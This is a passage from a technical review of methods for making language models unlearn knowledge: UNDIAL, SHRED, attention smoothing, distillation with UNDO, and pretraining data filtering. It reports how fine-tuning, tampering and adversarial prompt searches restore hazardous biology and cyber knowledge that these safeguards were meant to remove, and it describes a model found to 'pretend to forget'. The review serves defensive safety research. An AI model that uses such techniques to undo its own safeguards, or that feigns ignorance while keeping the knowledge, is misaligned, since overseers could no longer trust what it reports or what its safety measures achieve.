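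The other rule uses the dictionary of generic substitutes. The original model reads a passage in which "Skyball" replaces "Quidditch", and its predictions help form the target for the real passage. A name missing from the dictionary keeps all its associations.

To make a model forget a person, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, replace the person's name in a passage with someone else's. The frozen model acts as the teacher: it reads the altered passage, and its predictions become the training target for the original. This teacher treats the person as a stranger, so it guesses where a model prompted to feign ignorance might refuse. But if the substitute is famous, the teacher may supply the substitute's birthplace, and a new name won't hide whom the passage is about if it mentions owls and Hogwarts. The method also needs a name to replace, which a subject such as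 virology doesn't have.

Gandikota and colleagues compared Eldan and Russinovich's model with one trained on ELM's contrast between expert and novice prompts. They trained ELM on 3,000 short extracts from the novels and tested both models on a quiz they had expanded from two options to four. The table gives the percentages of correct answers for Llama-2-7B Chat and includes RMU, which also needs no role-play.

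| Method | Harry Potter quiz | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.4 | 47.0 |
| Eldan and Russinovich | 58.6 | 43.1 |
| RMU | 51.0 | 44.2 |
| ELM | 38.3 | 45.3 |

Eldan and Russinovich's training removed about a fifth of the original model's advantage over the 25% expected from guessing, and ELM removed about two thirds. ELM also damaged general knowledge less.

This is the most direct comparison of the two kinds of target, but it doesn't isolate the target's effect. ELM also trains on a retain set and on fluent replies, and it changes only some early layers. Gandikota and colleagues say that RMU might have done better with a more thorough search for settings. The comparison also uses Llama-2-7B, an old, small model, and doesn't cover the newer methods that avoid role-play.

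### Lowering the score of one word

Dong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *UNDIAL*, use a much simpler rule. The frozen model reads a passage from the forget set, and at each position the method subtracts a constant $\gamma$ from the raw score of the word that actually comes next. If the model gave that word a probability of $p$, its probability in the target is

$$\tilde p = \frac{p\,e^{-\gamma}}{1 - p + p\,e^{-\gamma}}$$

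and the other words share the rest in their original proportions. The student trains to match this target by cross-entropy. The rule assumes that an ignorant model would make the same predictions as the original, except that the right word would be less likely.

The subtraction divides the word's odds by $e^\gamma$, which is about 20 for $\gamma = 3$ and about 22,000 for $\gamma = 10$. With $\gamma = 3$, a word with a probability of 22% falls to 1.4%, but a word with a probability of 99% falls only to 83%. A low $\gamma$ can therefore leave the best-memorised text almost intact.

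Dong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-Neo, a model with 125 million parameters, using 15,000 passages that models in this family are known to recite. In the table, recitation measures how many three-token sequences in the model's continuation also occur in the real one. MAUVE measures how closely the model's other writing resembles human text, and perplexity measures how unpredictable that writing is. The table includes two strengths of negative preference optimisation (NPO), which lowers the probability of the original text without giving the model a fixed target.

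| Version | Recitation | MAUVE (higher is better) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.202 | 0.718 | 17.2 |
| UNDIAL, $\gamma = 3$ | 0.111 | 0.674 | 32.6 |
| UNDIAL, $\gamma = 10$ | 0.019 | 0.450 | 65.6 |
| UNDIAL, $\gamma = 30$ | 0.013 | 0.437 | 64.6 |
| NPO, weaker | 0.114 | 0.685 | 26.5 |
| NPO, stronger | 0.038 | 0.026 | 17.7 |

UNDIAL's main advantage is stability. At the stronger setting, NPO ruins the model's writing, whereas UNDIAL hardly changes between $\gamma = 10$ and $\gamma = 30$, because the right word's probability in the target is already close to zero at $\gamma = 10$. UNDIAL's weakest result is perplexity, which almost quadruples at $\gamma = 10$. This damage doesn't show up in the average score on six question-answering tests, which only falls from 0.503 to 0.499.

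The damage is unsurprising, since the rule applies to every word in the passage. Suppose grammar makes "to" 95% likely. The target probability falls to 49% with $\gamma = 3$ and to less than 0.1% with $\gamma = 10$, although a model that had never seen the passage would still predict "to". A prompted teacher might leave the probabilities of such words alone. Dong and colleagues also tried training only on nouns and names, which gave a better balance between forgetting and fluent writing.

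### Choosing which words to forget

*SHRED* chooses words by their probability instead of their grammar. It runs the frozen model on a passage from the forget set and ranks the positions by the probability the model assigns to the next word. By default, the half with the lowest probabilities become forget positions. Names, dates and technical terms tend to fall in that half, while punctuation and common phrases tend to fall in the other. The method skips the beginning of each passage, where words are hard to predict because there is little context.

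At a forget position, the target gives the actual next word a probability of zero. A stronger version also removes the most likely words that together make up 90% of the probability, to catch paraphrases. At every other position, the target is the original prediction, so SHRED needs no separate retain set.

The next table applies UNDIAL and both versions of SHRED to the prediction after "Harry Potter studies", where the passage continues with "magic". The probabilities for "magic", "at" and "the" are those Eldan and Russinovich reported for Llama-2-7B. The split of the remaining probability is invented, and the calculation ignores SHRED's restriction to the teacher's top candidates.

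| Target | "magic" | "at" | "the" | "witchcraft" | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prediction | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| UNDIAL, $\gamma = 3$ | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| SHRED, next word only | 0 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| SHRED, with the top 90% removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

UNDIAL and the basic version of SHRED give nearly the same target here. Both make "witchcraft" more likely, although it reveals the same knowledge as "magic". The stronger version of SHRED removes "witchcraft", but it also removes "at" and "the", which would surely have some probability in an ignorant model. UNDIAL and SHRED differ more at predictable words such as "to", where SHRED leaves the 95% probability unchanged.

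*SHRED* reports that selecting 50% to 75% of positions gave a better balance than selecting all of them, which it describes as essentially UNDIAL's approach. The method's best result comes from eight-billion-parameter models that researchers had pretrained from scratch, including a truly ignorant one for comparison. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how much a model's continuation of a factual text overlaps with the real one. The original model scored 1.000, the model pretrained without the texts 0.119 and the SHRED model 0.113. The SHRED model's MMLU accuracy was also within half a percentage point of the ignorant model's.

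The selection may miss part of a memorised fact, as one sample answer suggests. An invented author was born on June 9, 1951. The model that had never seen him gave his birthday as August 12, 1971, and the SHRED model gave it as March 25, 1951. *SHRED* counts the second answer as a successful hallucination, although the year is correct. The correct year could be luck, or it could follow from the method. Once "June 9" is in the passage, a model that has memorised the date can easily predict "1951", so the year may fall in the half that the student learns to preserve. Chen and colleagues' prompted teacher had a similar weakness when it completed "Jasper" with "Norwood".

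SHRED's weakest result is on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, where it lowered Zephyr-7B's score by only about three to five percentage points. SHRED's developers attribute this to poor overlap between the forget set and the quiz. They looked at five questions whose answers shared a keyword with the forget set and found that only one concerned the same knowledge. In another, the shared word was "address", which meant a network address in the document and a memory location in the question. They estimate that the forget set contains the answers to 10–15% of the questions.

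This comparison assumes the estimate is right, although five questions are far too few to make it reliable. Zephyr started at about 44%. Reducing those questions to guesses would lower its score by two or three points if it knew them no better than the rest, or by eight to eleven if it knew all of them. SHRED's small drop is therefore compatible with completely forgetting the forget set. ELM's drop to 27.2% is too large to come from that alone, so ELM must have suppressed knowledge from other texts. A developer who wants to remove dangerous knowledge would prefer ELM's result, even though SHRED's may be closer to a model retrained without the forget set.

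### Blurring the model's attention

Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, change how the teacher reads, and leave its output scores alone. When a language model processes a word, its attention mechanism gives each earlier word a weight and mixes information from them in proportion. The weights are

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\tau\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

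where $QK^\top$ contains scores for how relevant each earlier word is and $d_k$ is the length of the vectors that produce them. The temperature $\tau$ is normally 1, and raising it makes the weights more even. Suppose one word has 90% of the weight and ten others have 1% each. At $\tau = 2.3$, which Zare Zade and colleagues used in all their main tests on invented authors, that word's share falls to 41%. The student then learns to match the blurred teacher's predictions on the forget set.

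The method assumes that recalling a fact requires precise attention to a few words, while grammar depends on a broader mix of words. To check this, Zare Zade and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the factual words in answers about the invented authors. As the temperature rose, the probability of the correct factual words fell much faster than that of words such as "is" and "the". Blurring only layers 6 to 8 worked nearly as well as blurring every layer, which fits other evidence that early layers hold much of a model's factual knowledge. Above a temperature of 4, the teacher almost always wrote gibberish.

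They also offer a proof that some range of temperatures removes facts and preserves fluency. But the proof assumes that facts disappear at a lower temperature than the one at which grammar starts to degrade, so the support for the method is experimental.

The main result comes from TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. When the forget set covered 20 authors, attention smoothing raised a combined forgetting score from 3.2 to 78.7 out of 100, while a combined score for other knowledge fell only from 75.9 to 73.8. The best version of training on "I don't know" scored 61.3 on forgetting. Adding that refusal training to attention smoothing raised the forgetting score to 86.9. The highest-scoring model can therefore be the least convincing imitation of ignorance, because the retrained model in *SHRED*'s example made up a date instead of refusing.

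Blurred attention probably introduces a different error, because it weakens the model's ability to look back at earlier sentences. Even a truly ignorant model can use that ability to repeat a name the passage has already given. The teacher may therefore seem ignorant partly because it uses the passage poorly. Testing it on passages with invented facts would separate the two effects, since the answer is in the text and the model can't know it from training.

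On WMDP, the method lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy to 32.1% in biology and 31.7% in cybersecurity, slightly above ELM's 29.7% and 27.2%. But for this test Zare Zade and colleagues trained the model to match the blurred teacher's activations in one layer instead of its predictions, so the result is weak evidence of how well the blurred predictions work as a target.

### The distance from a model that never saw the text

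To match a retrained model, UNDIAL would need a different $\gamma$ for each word. Suppose a model that never saw an invented author gives "June" a one-in-twelve probability of being his birth month. If the original model gives it 99%, $\gamma$ should be about 7.0, and if the original gives it 60%, about 2.8. Using 7.0 in the 60% case would lower the probability to 0.1%, far below one in twelve, which is inverted knowledge. SHRED's target inverts knowledge at every forget position because, like Chen and colleagues' masking, it gives the correct word zero probability.

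Both methods would also have to move probability away from synonyms and related facts, which would require a way to identify words that express the same knowledge. Name swapping would need a substitute the model knows nothing about, in a passage without other clues. Attention smoothing would need a temperature that stops recall without affecting reading. A developer would have to retrain a model to check whether each condition held.

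The news part of MUSE, a benchmark of BBC articles, provides such a model. The original model is a Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on articles to forget and articles to keep, and the retrained model saw only the articles to keep. The scores in all but the last column measure overlap with the right text, from 0 to 100. The last column is a privacy score, which measures how easily an outsider can tell the forgotten articles from unseen ones, relative to the retrained model. Zero means no difference, a negative value means that the articles are still familiar to the model, and a positive value means that they are less familiar than unseen text. Attention smoothing appears in two versions, one trained on the actual words of the articles to keep and the other on the original model's predictions for them.

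| Model | Recited articles | Forgotten facts | Retained facts | Privacy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.9 | 64.4 | 55.5 | −99.8 |
| Retrained | 20.2 | 32.8 | 56.0 | 0 |
| Attention smoothing, own words | 8.3 | 48.0 | 46.2 | 22.8 |
| Attention smoothing, predictions | 8.8 | 46.8 | 52.2 | 59.6 |
| SHRED | 20.2 | – | 38.9 | −12.2 |

The SHRED figures come from a separate set of runs, in which the retrained model scored 20.8 for recitation and 55.0 for retained facts. SHRED matches the retrained model almost exactly on recitation but loses nearly a third of the facts it should keep. Compared with the retrained model, attention smoothing recites too little and retains too many of the forgotten facts. This is its weakest result, and averaging the two scores would hide it.

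After forgetting the invented authors, the SHRED model gave right answers about real authors an average probability of 0.25, compared with 0.07 for the retrained model. *SHRED* presents this as recovered knowledge, because fine-tuning on invented authors had crowded out facts about real ones. The higher score may well be an improvement, but it makes the SHRED model less like the retrained model it is supposed to resemble.

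These scores summarise answers and don't compare whole distributions. Among these papers, *UNDIAL* comes closest to making that comparison. Dong and colleagues plotted the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their student and MUSE's reference models during training. The divergence levelled off for their student, but for gradient ascent and NPO it rose much higher, until those models collapsed. Values of $\gamma$ from 2 to 8 gave similar final divergences on the forget set, while larger values did more harm on the retain set.

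The plots' scales run into the thousands, too large for a divergence per word, so the values are probably sums over many words. They rank the methods but don't show how close the student came to ignorance at any particular word. They also describe the trained student, so they mix errors in the target with errors in training. A developer could separate the two by comparing the retrained model's predictions with a prompted teacher's and with UNDIAL's altered ones on the same passages, before training any student. That would test whether lowering a word's score imitates ignorance better than prompting for it.

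Models with similar scores can also differ in ways that appear only with more training. *SHRED* fine-tuned models on 40 of the 400 forgotten questions about invented authors and measured the average probability they gave to the right answers. That probability rose by 0.05 for the retrained model and 0.15 for the SHRED model.

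## What imitating ignorance leaves in the weights

The SHRED model relearned forgotten facts faster than a model that had never seen them. The student may have copied a training target that imitated ignorance poorly, or the training may have changed the student's answers but left the knowledge in its weights. A teacher that imitated ignorance better would fix only the first problem.

A thought experiment with a flawless teacher can tell the two apart. This teacher assigns every text exactly the same probability as a model that never learned the subject, so it never leaks an answer or refuses where an ignorant model would guess. If a student matched this teacher and still regained the knowledge easily, the target could not be the cause.

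### Learning from a truly ignorant model

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment with models small enough to train from scratch several times. For each of two skills, they trained an original model with the skill and an oracle that never learned it.

| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Skill to keep | English | Addition and subtraction |
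| Skill to remove | Korean | Multiplication and division |
| Size of each model | 100 million parameters | 300 million parameters |
| Original model's training text | 1 billion tokens each of English and Korean | All four operations, mixed with English |
| Oracle's training text | 1 billion tokens of English | Addition and subtraction, mixed with English |
| Text used to bring the skill back | About 8 million tokens | About 2 million tokens |

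The oracle then taught two students. One started from the original model's weights, as the students in ELM and DUET do, and the other from random weights. Both trained to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the oracle, on text that included the Korean or the multiplication problems. The divergence fell to almost zero for both.

Lee and colleagues then trained the oracle and both students on the missing skill for 500 steps to try to bring it back. They used ten learning rates and, at each point, kept the result that most favoured the attacker. The student that started from the original weights regained the skill quickly, while the one that started from random weights was about as slow as the oracle. This held at every learning rate.

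The researchers say that even the arithmetic oracle reached about 50% under this attack, so the evidence for surviving knowledge is the difference in relearning speed. In the Korean test, the attack used less than 1% as much Korean text as the original model was trained on.

Small differences between student and teacher can remain even when the divergence is almost zero, and these might help the student relearn. But the student with random weights also matched its teacher imperfectly, and it relearned slowly. Scale is a bigger doubt, because these models are tiny and Korean made up half of the original language model's training text. Removing one subfield of virology from a large model could go differently.

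### Two models with the same outputs

A model with only two weights shows how identical behaviour can hide a difference. An early weight $a$ turns the input $x$ into an internal signal $h$, and a later weight $b$ turns the signal into the output $y$:

$$h = ax, \qquad y = bh$$

Suppose the skill to remove is multiplying by five. The unlearned model had $a = 1$ and $b = 5$ until unlearning set $a$ to 0. The ignorant model never learned the skill and has $a = 0$ and $b = 0.1$. Both now output 0 for every input, so testing their answers cannot distinguish them.

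Both models are then retrained on one example, with input 1 and correct output 5. With the loss $\frac{1}{2}(y-5)^2$, the slope with respect to $a$ is $(y-5)\,b$, which is −25 for the unlearned model and −0.5 for the ignorant one. One training step of size 0.04 moves the unlearned model's $a$ back to 1, and it outputs 5 again. A step of the same size moves the ignorant model's $a$ to 0.02, and it outputs 0.002.

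Training on outputs requires only that $y$ be 0. Changing $a$ is enough for that, so nothing pushes $b$ away from 5. A language model has billions of weights instead of two, but the same effect could explain why a single good solution often restored most of a password-locked model's performance.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a related problem in terms of the loss. Negative preference optimisation leaves a model at a sharp minimum, where a small change to the weights is enough to reverse the unlearning. A remedy called sharpness-aware minimisation trains the model to withstand the worst small change $\delta$, which in outline means solving

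$$\min_\theta \Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} L_f(\theta + \delta) + \lambda_r L_r(\theta)\Big]$$

where $\rho$ limits the size of the change. Lee and colleagues tested this remedy too, and its effect also weakened considerably as the retraining became stronger.

### Starting from random weights

A developer who wants to remove a skill from a real model usually has no oracle, so Lee and colleagues used models that had gone through ordinary unlearning instead. They tested three unlearning methods: RMU, a variant of gradient ascent, and a method that pushes the model's predictions on the forget set towards equal probabilities for all words. Each needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. A student with random weights then learned from the unlearned model's predictions on the unlabelled pretraining text.

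These students regained the skill much more slowly than their teachers did, and some were nearly as slow as the oracle. The arithmetic student taught by RMU's model had the weakest result. Its teacher was also worse than the equal-probabilities teacher, judging by the percentages of correct answers.

| Arithmetic teacher | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 87.5 | 86.8 |
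| Equal probabilities | 80 | 1.3 |
| RMU | 62 | 6.8 |

Lee and colleagues suggest that the result depends on how well the teacher separates what to keep from what to remove. A prompted teacher's faults would therefore matter more to a student with random weights, which knows nothing at first. If the teacher still gives the right answer a probability of 8%, the student learns the fact from the teacher. This is an inference, because none of the teachers in these experiments was a prompted model.

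A student can also pick up a skill from closely related text. This seems to have happened in two preliminary experiments the researchers ran with simple stories. In one, they made a small model unlearn how to tell stories involving trees and trained a new student on its predictions, but the student was easy to retrain. In the other, they left the teacher unchanged and removed the unwanted material from the student's training text. The student still acquired the skill, because the teacher's predictions on the remaining stories contained enough information about it. The same filtering did work for Korean, which is easy to separate from English.

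For example, if a travel article contains the words "Scotland's most famous school is", a teacher that knows the Harry Potter novels will give some probability to "Hogwarts", and a new student can learn the connection without reading the books. A prompted teacher would therefore have to simulate ignorance throughout the pretraining text, not just on the forget set. If its instruction also damaged unrelated answers, as one did for Thaker and colleagues, the student would have no earlier knowledge to rely on instead.

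### Damaging the weights first

In these experiments, a student with random weights trained for as many steps as the original model had. To reduce this cost, Lee and colleagues developed a compromise, Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO). They unlearn the skill, damage the resulting model, and train the damaged copy to match the undamaged one. The damage is

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

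where $N$ is random noise of the kind that sets a new model's starting weights. With $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ the model starts again from scratch. In their main comparison, $\alpha$ was 0.6 and $\beta$ was 0.1, so each weight kept 40% of its value and received noise at 6% of the usual starting scale. Most of the damage is therefore shrinkage. The amount of noise made little difference in most settings.

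They measured robustness by performance $P$ on the forgotten skill after an attack:

$$R = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{oracle}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

A value of 0 means the model is as easy to retrain as one with ordinary unlearning, and 1 means it is as resistant as the oracle. For Korean, robustness rose roughly in proportion to the computation used for repair, and an $\alpha$ of 0.2 already helped noticeably. Arithmetic needed an $\alpha$ of at least 0.55.

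At its strongest, UNDO matched the oracle's robustness using 60% to 80% of the computation that retraining would take. The researchers estimated that about half that robustness would take around 30%. If that share applied to Llama-2-7B, it would be about 55,000 GPU-hours, compared with one GPU-hour for Eldan and Russinovich's fine-tuning. The share could be lower for a large developer, since the researchers were surprised by how much computation distillation took and suspect that they pretrained their models too briefly.

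UNDO did less well on a real model. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B with $\alpha = 0.25$ and no noise, and tested it on WMDP with seven kinds of attack. It consistently slowed relearning, but it lowered the average MMLU score by 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general knowledge. They attribute the weaker result to too little repair training, which used only 0.015% as much text as the model's pretraining.

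### An answer that appears before "forgot"

Retraining reveals surviving knowledge by bringing it back, but researchers can also look for the knowledge inside the model as it works. In *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024) did this with models they had trained to forget on request. The user puts a subject between two special markers before a question. The model should reply "forgot" if the question concerns that subject and answer normally otherwise.

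To see what the model would say at each layer, they used the logit lens. A language model normally converts only its last layer's activations into word probabilities, but the lens applies the same conversion to any layer $l$:

$$p_l = \text{softmax}\big(\text{LN}(h_l)\,W_u\big)$$

Here $h_l$ is the layer's activations, LN rescales them, and $W_u$ is the matrix that normally produces the word scores.

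One question was where to find the Eiffel Tower. The lens showed "Paris" partway through the marker that ends the user's turn, whether the model was told to forget Paris or Japan. When it was told to forget Paris, "forgot" appeared only in the last layer, at the last token before the reply. Takashiro and colleagues conclude that the model pretends to forget.

The training almost guarantees that the model keeps the fact, because it has to output "forgot" when the marked subject is Paris and "Paris" when it is Japan. Permanent unlearning would give the model no such reason to keep it. The study shows that fine-tuning can teach a model to switch between stating a fact and withholding it, but it doesn't show that permanent unlearning works the same way.

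The numerical evidence is also weaker than the example suggests. Takashiro and colleagues calculated a score from the number of layers in which the lens ranks the right answer first. For Llama-2-7B with low-rank training, the score was 0.03 on questions like those in training and 0.14 on general facts. Their formula adds up the layers, so 0.03 would mean that the right answer ranked first in only one layer for about every 33 questions. If the scores are shares of the model's 32 layers, 0.03 is about one layer per question, and the highest score they report for any model, 0.42, is about 13 layers.

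Low scores don't show that the knowledge is gone, either. When the researchers trained only the last layer, the score was 0.00 in nearly every test, which they interpret as aggressive forgetting. But this training shouldn't change any earlier layer, so those layers can still contribute whatever they contributed to the answer before, even though the lens failed to detect it.

### What a probe can show

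A linear probe is more sensitive than the logit lens because it learns how to read the activations. It is a small classifier,

$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}(Wh + c)$$

where $h$ is one layer's activations and training sets $W$ and $c$ on questions with known answers. If the probe then answers new questions well above chance, the activations contain information about the right answers in a form that a weighted sum can extract. That wouldn't prove that the model itself uses the information.

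Gandikota and colleagues trained such probes on Zephyr-7B after applying ELM to it. The probes scored near chance at every layer, for both biology and cybersecurity, and so did probes of the RMU model. Unlike the model that replied "forgot", the ELM model doesn't seem to form the right answer and then replace it with another.

But a probe reads activations, and knowledge can remain in weights that no longer receive the signal they need. In the two-weight example, the signal $h$ is always 0 after unlearning, so a probe of $h$ would find nothing, although the later weight is still 5. ELM could work in a similar way, because it changes only a few early layers. Text about the erased subjects produced activations of unusual size in the early layers, but the size returned to normal in the middle layers. This is consistent with the edit interrupting recall early on, though it isn't proof.

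Retraining tests the weights more directly. Gandikota and colleagues trained the edited model on the original forget set and measured its WMDP scores again.

| Subject | Before ELM | After ELM | After retraining | Share of the loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 64.4% | 29.7% | 42.2% | 36% |
| Cybersecurity | 44.3% | 27.2% | 29.4% | 13% |

The rise in biology is far too large to be chance, but the rise in cybersecurity could be. Gandikota and colleagues conclude that retraining can restore the knowledge, but with more difficulty.

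It isn't clear how much of the biology gain is knowledge the model had before unlearning. A model that never had that knowledge would also learn something from the forget set, and Gandikota and colleagues had no such model to retrain for comparison. The small rise in cybersecurity is also ambiguous, because ELM may have removed that knowledge more thoroughly, or the forget set may have been too unrelated to the quiz to revive it.

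A better test is to retrain the model on some of the forgotten facts and measure its accuracy on others. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) unlearns a collection of facts, retrains on 80% of it and tests on the remaining 20%, with as little overlap in content between the two parts as possible. After unlearning with RMU, retraining raised accuracy on the held-out cybersecurity facts from 28.7% to 54.6%. The retraining text didn't contain those facts, so most of the gain probably came from knowledge still in the weights. With the most resistant combination of RMU and newer techniques, accuracy still rose from 31.7% to 43.3%. Near-chance probe results after RMU were therefore poor evidence that the knowledge was gone, and the same caution should apply to ELM.

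Even without retraining, the RMU model shows signs that some knowledge survived. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025), it gave properly formatted answers to only 37% of the WMDP biology questions, but 39% of those answers were right. On the other questions, the answer letter it rated most probable was right 25% of the time. The questions it answered properly may have been easier, but its overall score of 30% still averages two kinds of behaviour.

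The broadest robustness test of ELM is in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), which includes it among eight unlearning methods. The test isn't fully independent, because Gandikota is a co-author. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that circuit breaking resisted tampering better than ELM and the other methods in that test. Circuit breaking trains the model so that its activations on harmful text point in directions unrelated to their original ones. *Deep Ignorance* also cites the test, along with several other papers, as evidence that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, can consistently undo existing protections.

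### Models that never read the material

O'Brien and colleagues avoided the problem by removing biology-related text before training began. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, some on the full text and some on a filtered version. Their stricter filter discarded every document with at least two terms from a list they compiled from WMDP's biology forget set. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase.

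A milder filter passed the flagged documents from the final phase to a small classifier, which let about half of them through. Filtering with the classifier used less than 1% of the computation for training. Neither filter noticeably reduced general knowledge outside biology.

Ignorance was harder to measure than to produce. The unfiltered model scored about 50% on WMDP's biology questions, not far above what always choosing the longest option would give. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used 868 questions that three other models could not guess from the options alone, and 1,076 questions for which they compared the probability of each full answer without listing the options. The filtered models scored at chance on the second set but above chance on the first, where circuit breaking gave lower scores than filtering.

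The order reversed when O'Brien and colleagues attacked the weights. They fine-tuned every model on about 305 million tokens from the forget set, for up to 10,000 steps, which took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the models with circuit breaking. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles with no special connection to biology also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' scores. Those articles could hardly have taught the model that much about bioweapons, so circuit breaking must have left the knowledge in place.

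This doesn't show how ELM would perform under the same attack. Gandikota and colleagues used a different model and a different version of the quiz, so their 42.2% can't be compared directly with these results. It would be informative to apply ELM to O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model and retrain it alongside the filtered model, which would provide the truly ignorant comparison that the ELM experiment lacked.

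True ignorance has limits as a safeguard. When O'Brien and colleagues put an abstract containing the answer before the question, the models trained on filtered data answered well. Circuit breaking largely prevented this, and adding it to a filtered model also improved resistance to several other attacks. No combination of defenses withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied abstract.

Teaching false facts didn't help either. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the forget set with errors and added the altered text to the training data of filtered models. This often raised the models' biology scores, perhaps because text that merely sounded like biology helped them exploit shortcuts in the quiz.

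### When nobody can retrain the model

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, and it requires access to the training text. A developer who discovers an unwanted ability in a finished model, or who works with someone else's open model, may have neither the text nor the computing power to retrain it. Suppressing the behaviour is then the only practical option, and how much it helps depends on what users can do with the model.

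If the developer keeps the weights private and doesn't let users fine-tune the model, outsiders can't use the retraining attacks in these experiments, so the main concern is whether a prompt can extract the knowledge. Gandikota and colleagues tested ELM with an attack that automatically searches for a nonsensical string of 20 tokens to add to a harmful question. The original models began to answer within 200 steps of the search, while ELM's models had produced nothing useful after more than 5,000.

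For this purpose, it may not matter that the weights still contain the knowledge, as long as the student reliably refuses or fails. Training on acted ignorance alone did not ensure this for Chen and colleagues, whose student still got half of the forced-choice questions right. An automated search is also only one kind of attack. Gandikota and colleagues warn that their tests may miss remaining knowledge and create a false sense of security, and they advise against relying on unlearning alone.

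The argument is weaker if customers can fine-tune the model through the developer's service. The Wikipedia experiment suggests that a customer could remove circuit breaking by accident, without supplying any dangerous text. Suppression protects even less when the weights are open. It may stop casual users, but anyone who can run a few hundred training steps has a good chance of undoing it, and the developer can't recall copies already released.

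Suppression is also useful as a first step before distillation. Developers often distil a large model into a smaller one, and Lee and colleagues point out that applying unlearning to the large model first adds little compute. If the smaller model starts from random weights, it can learn only what the large model's predictions reveal.
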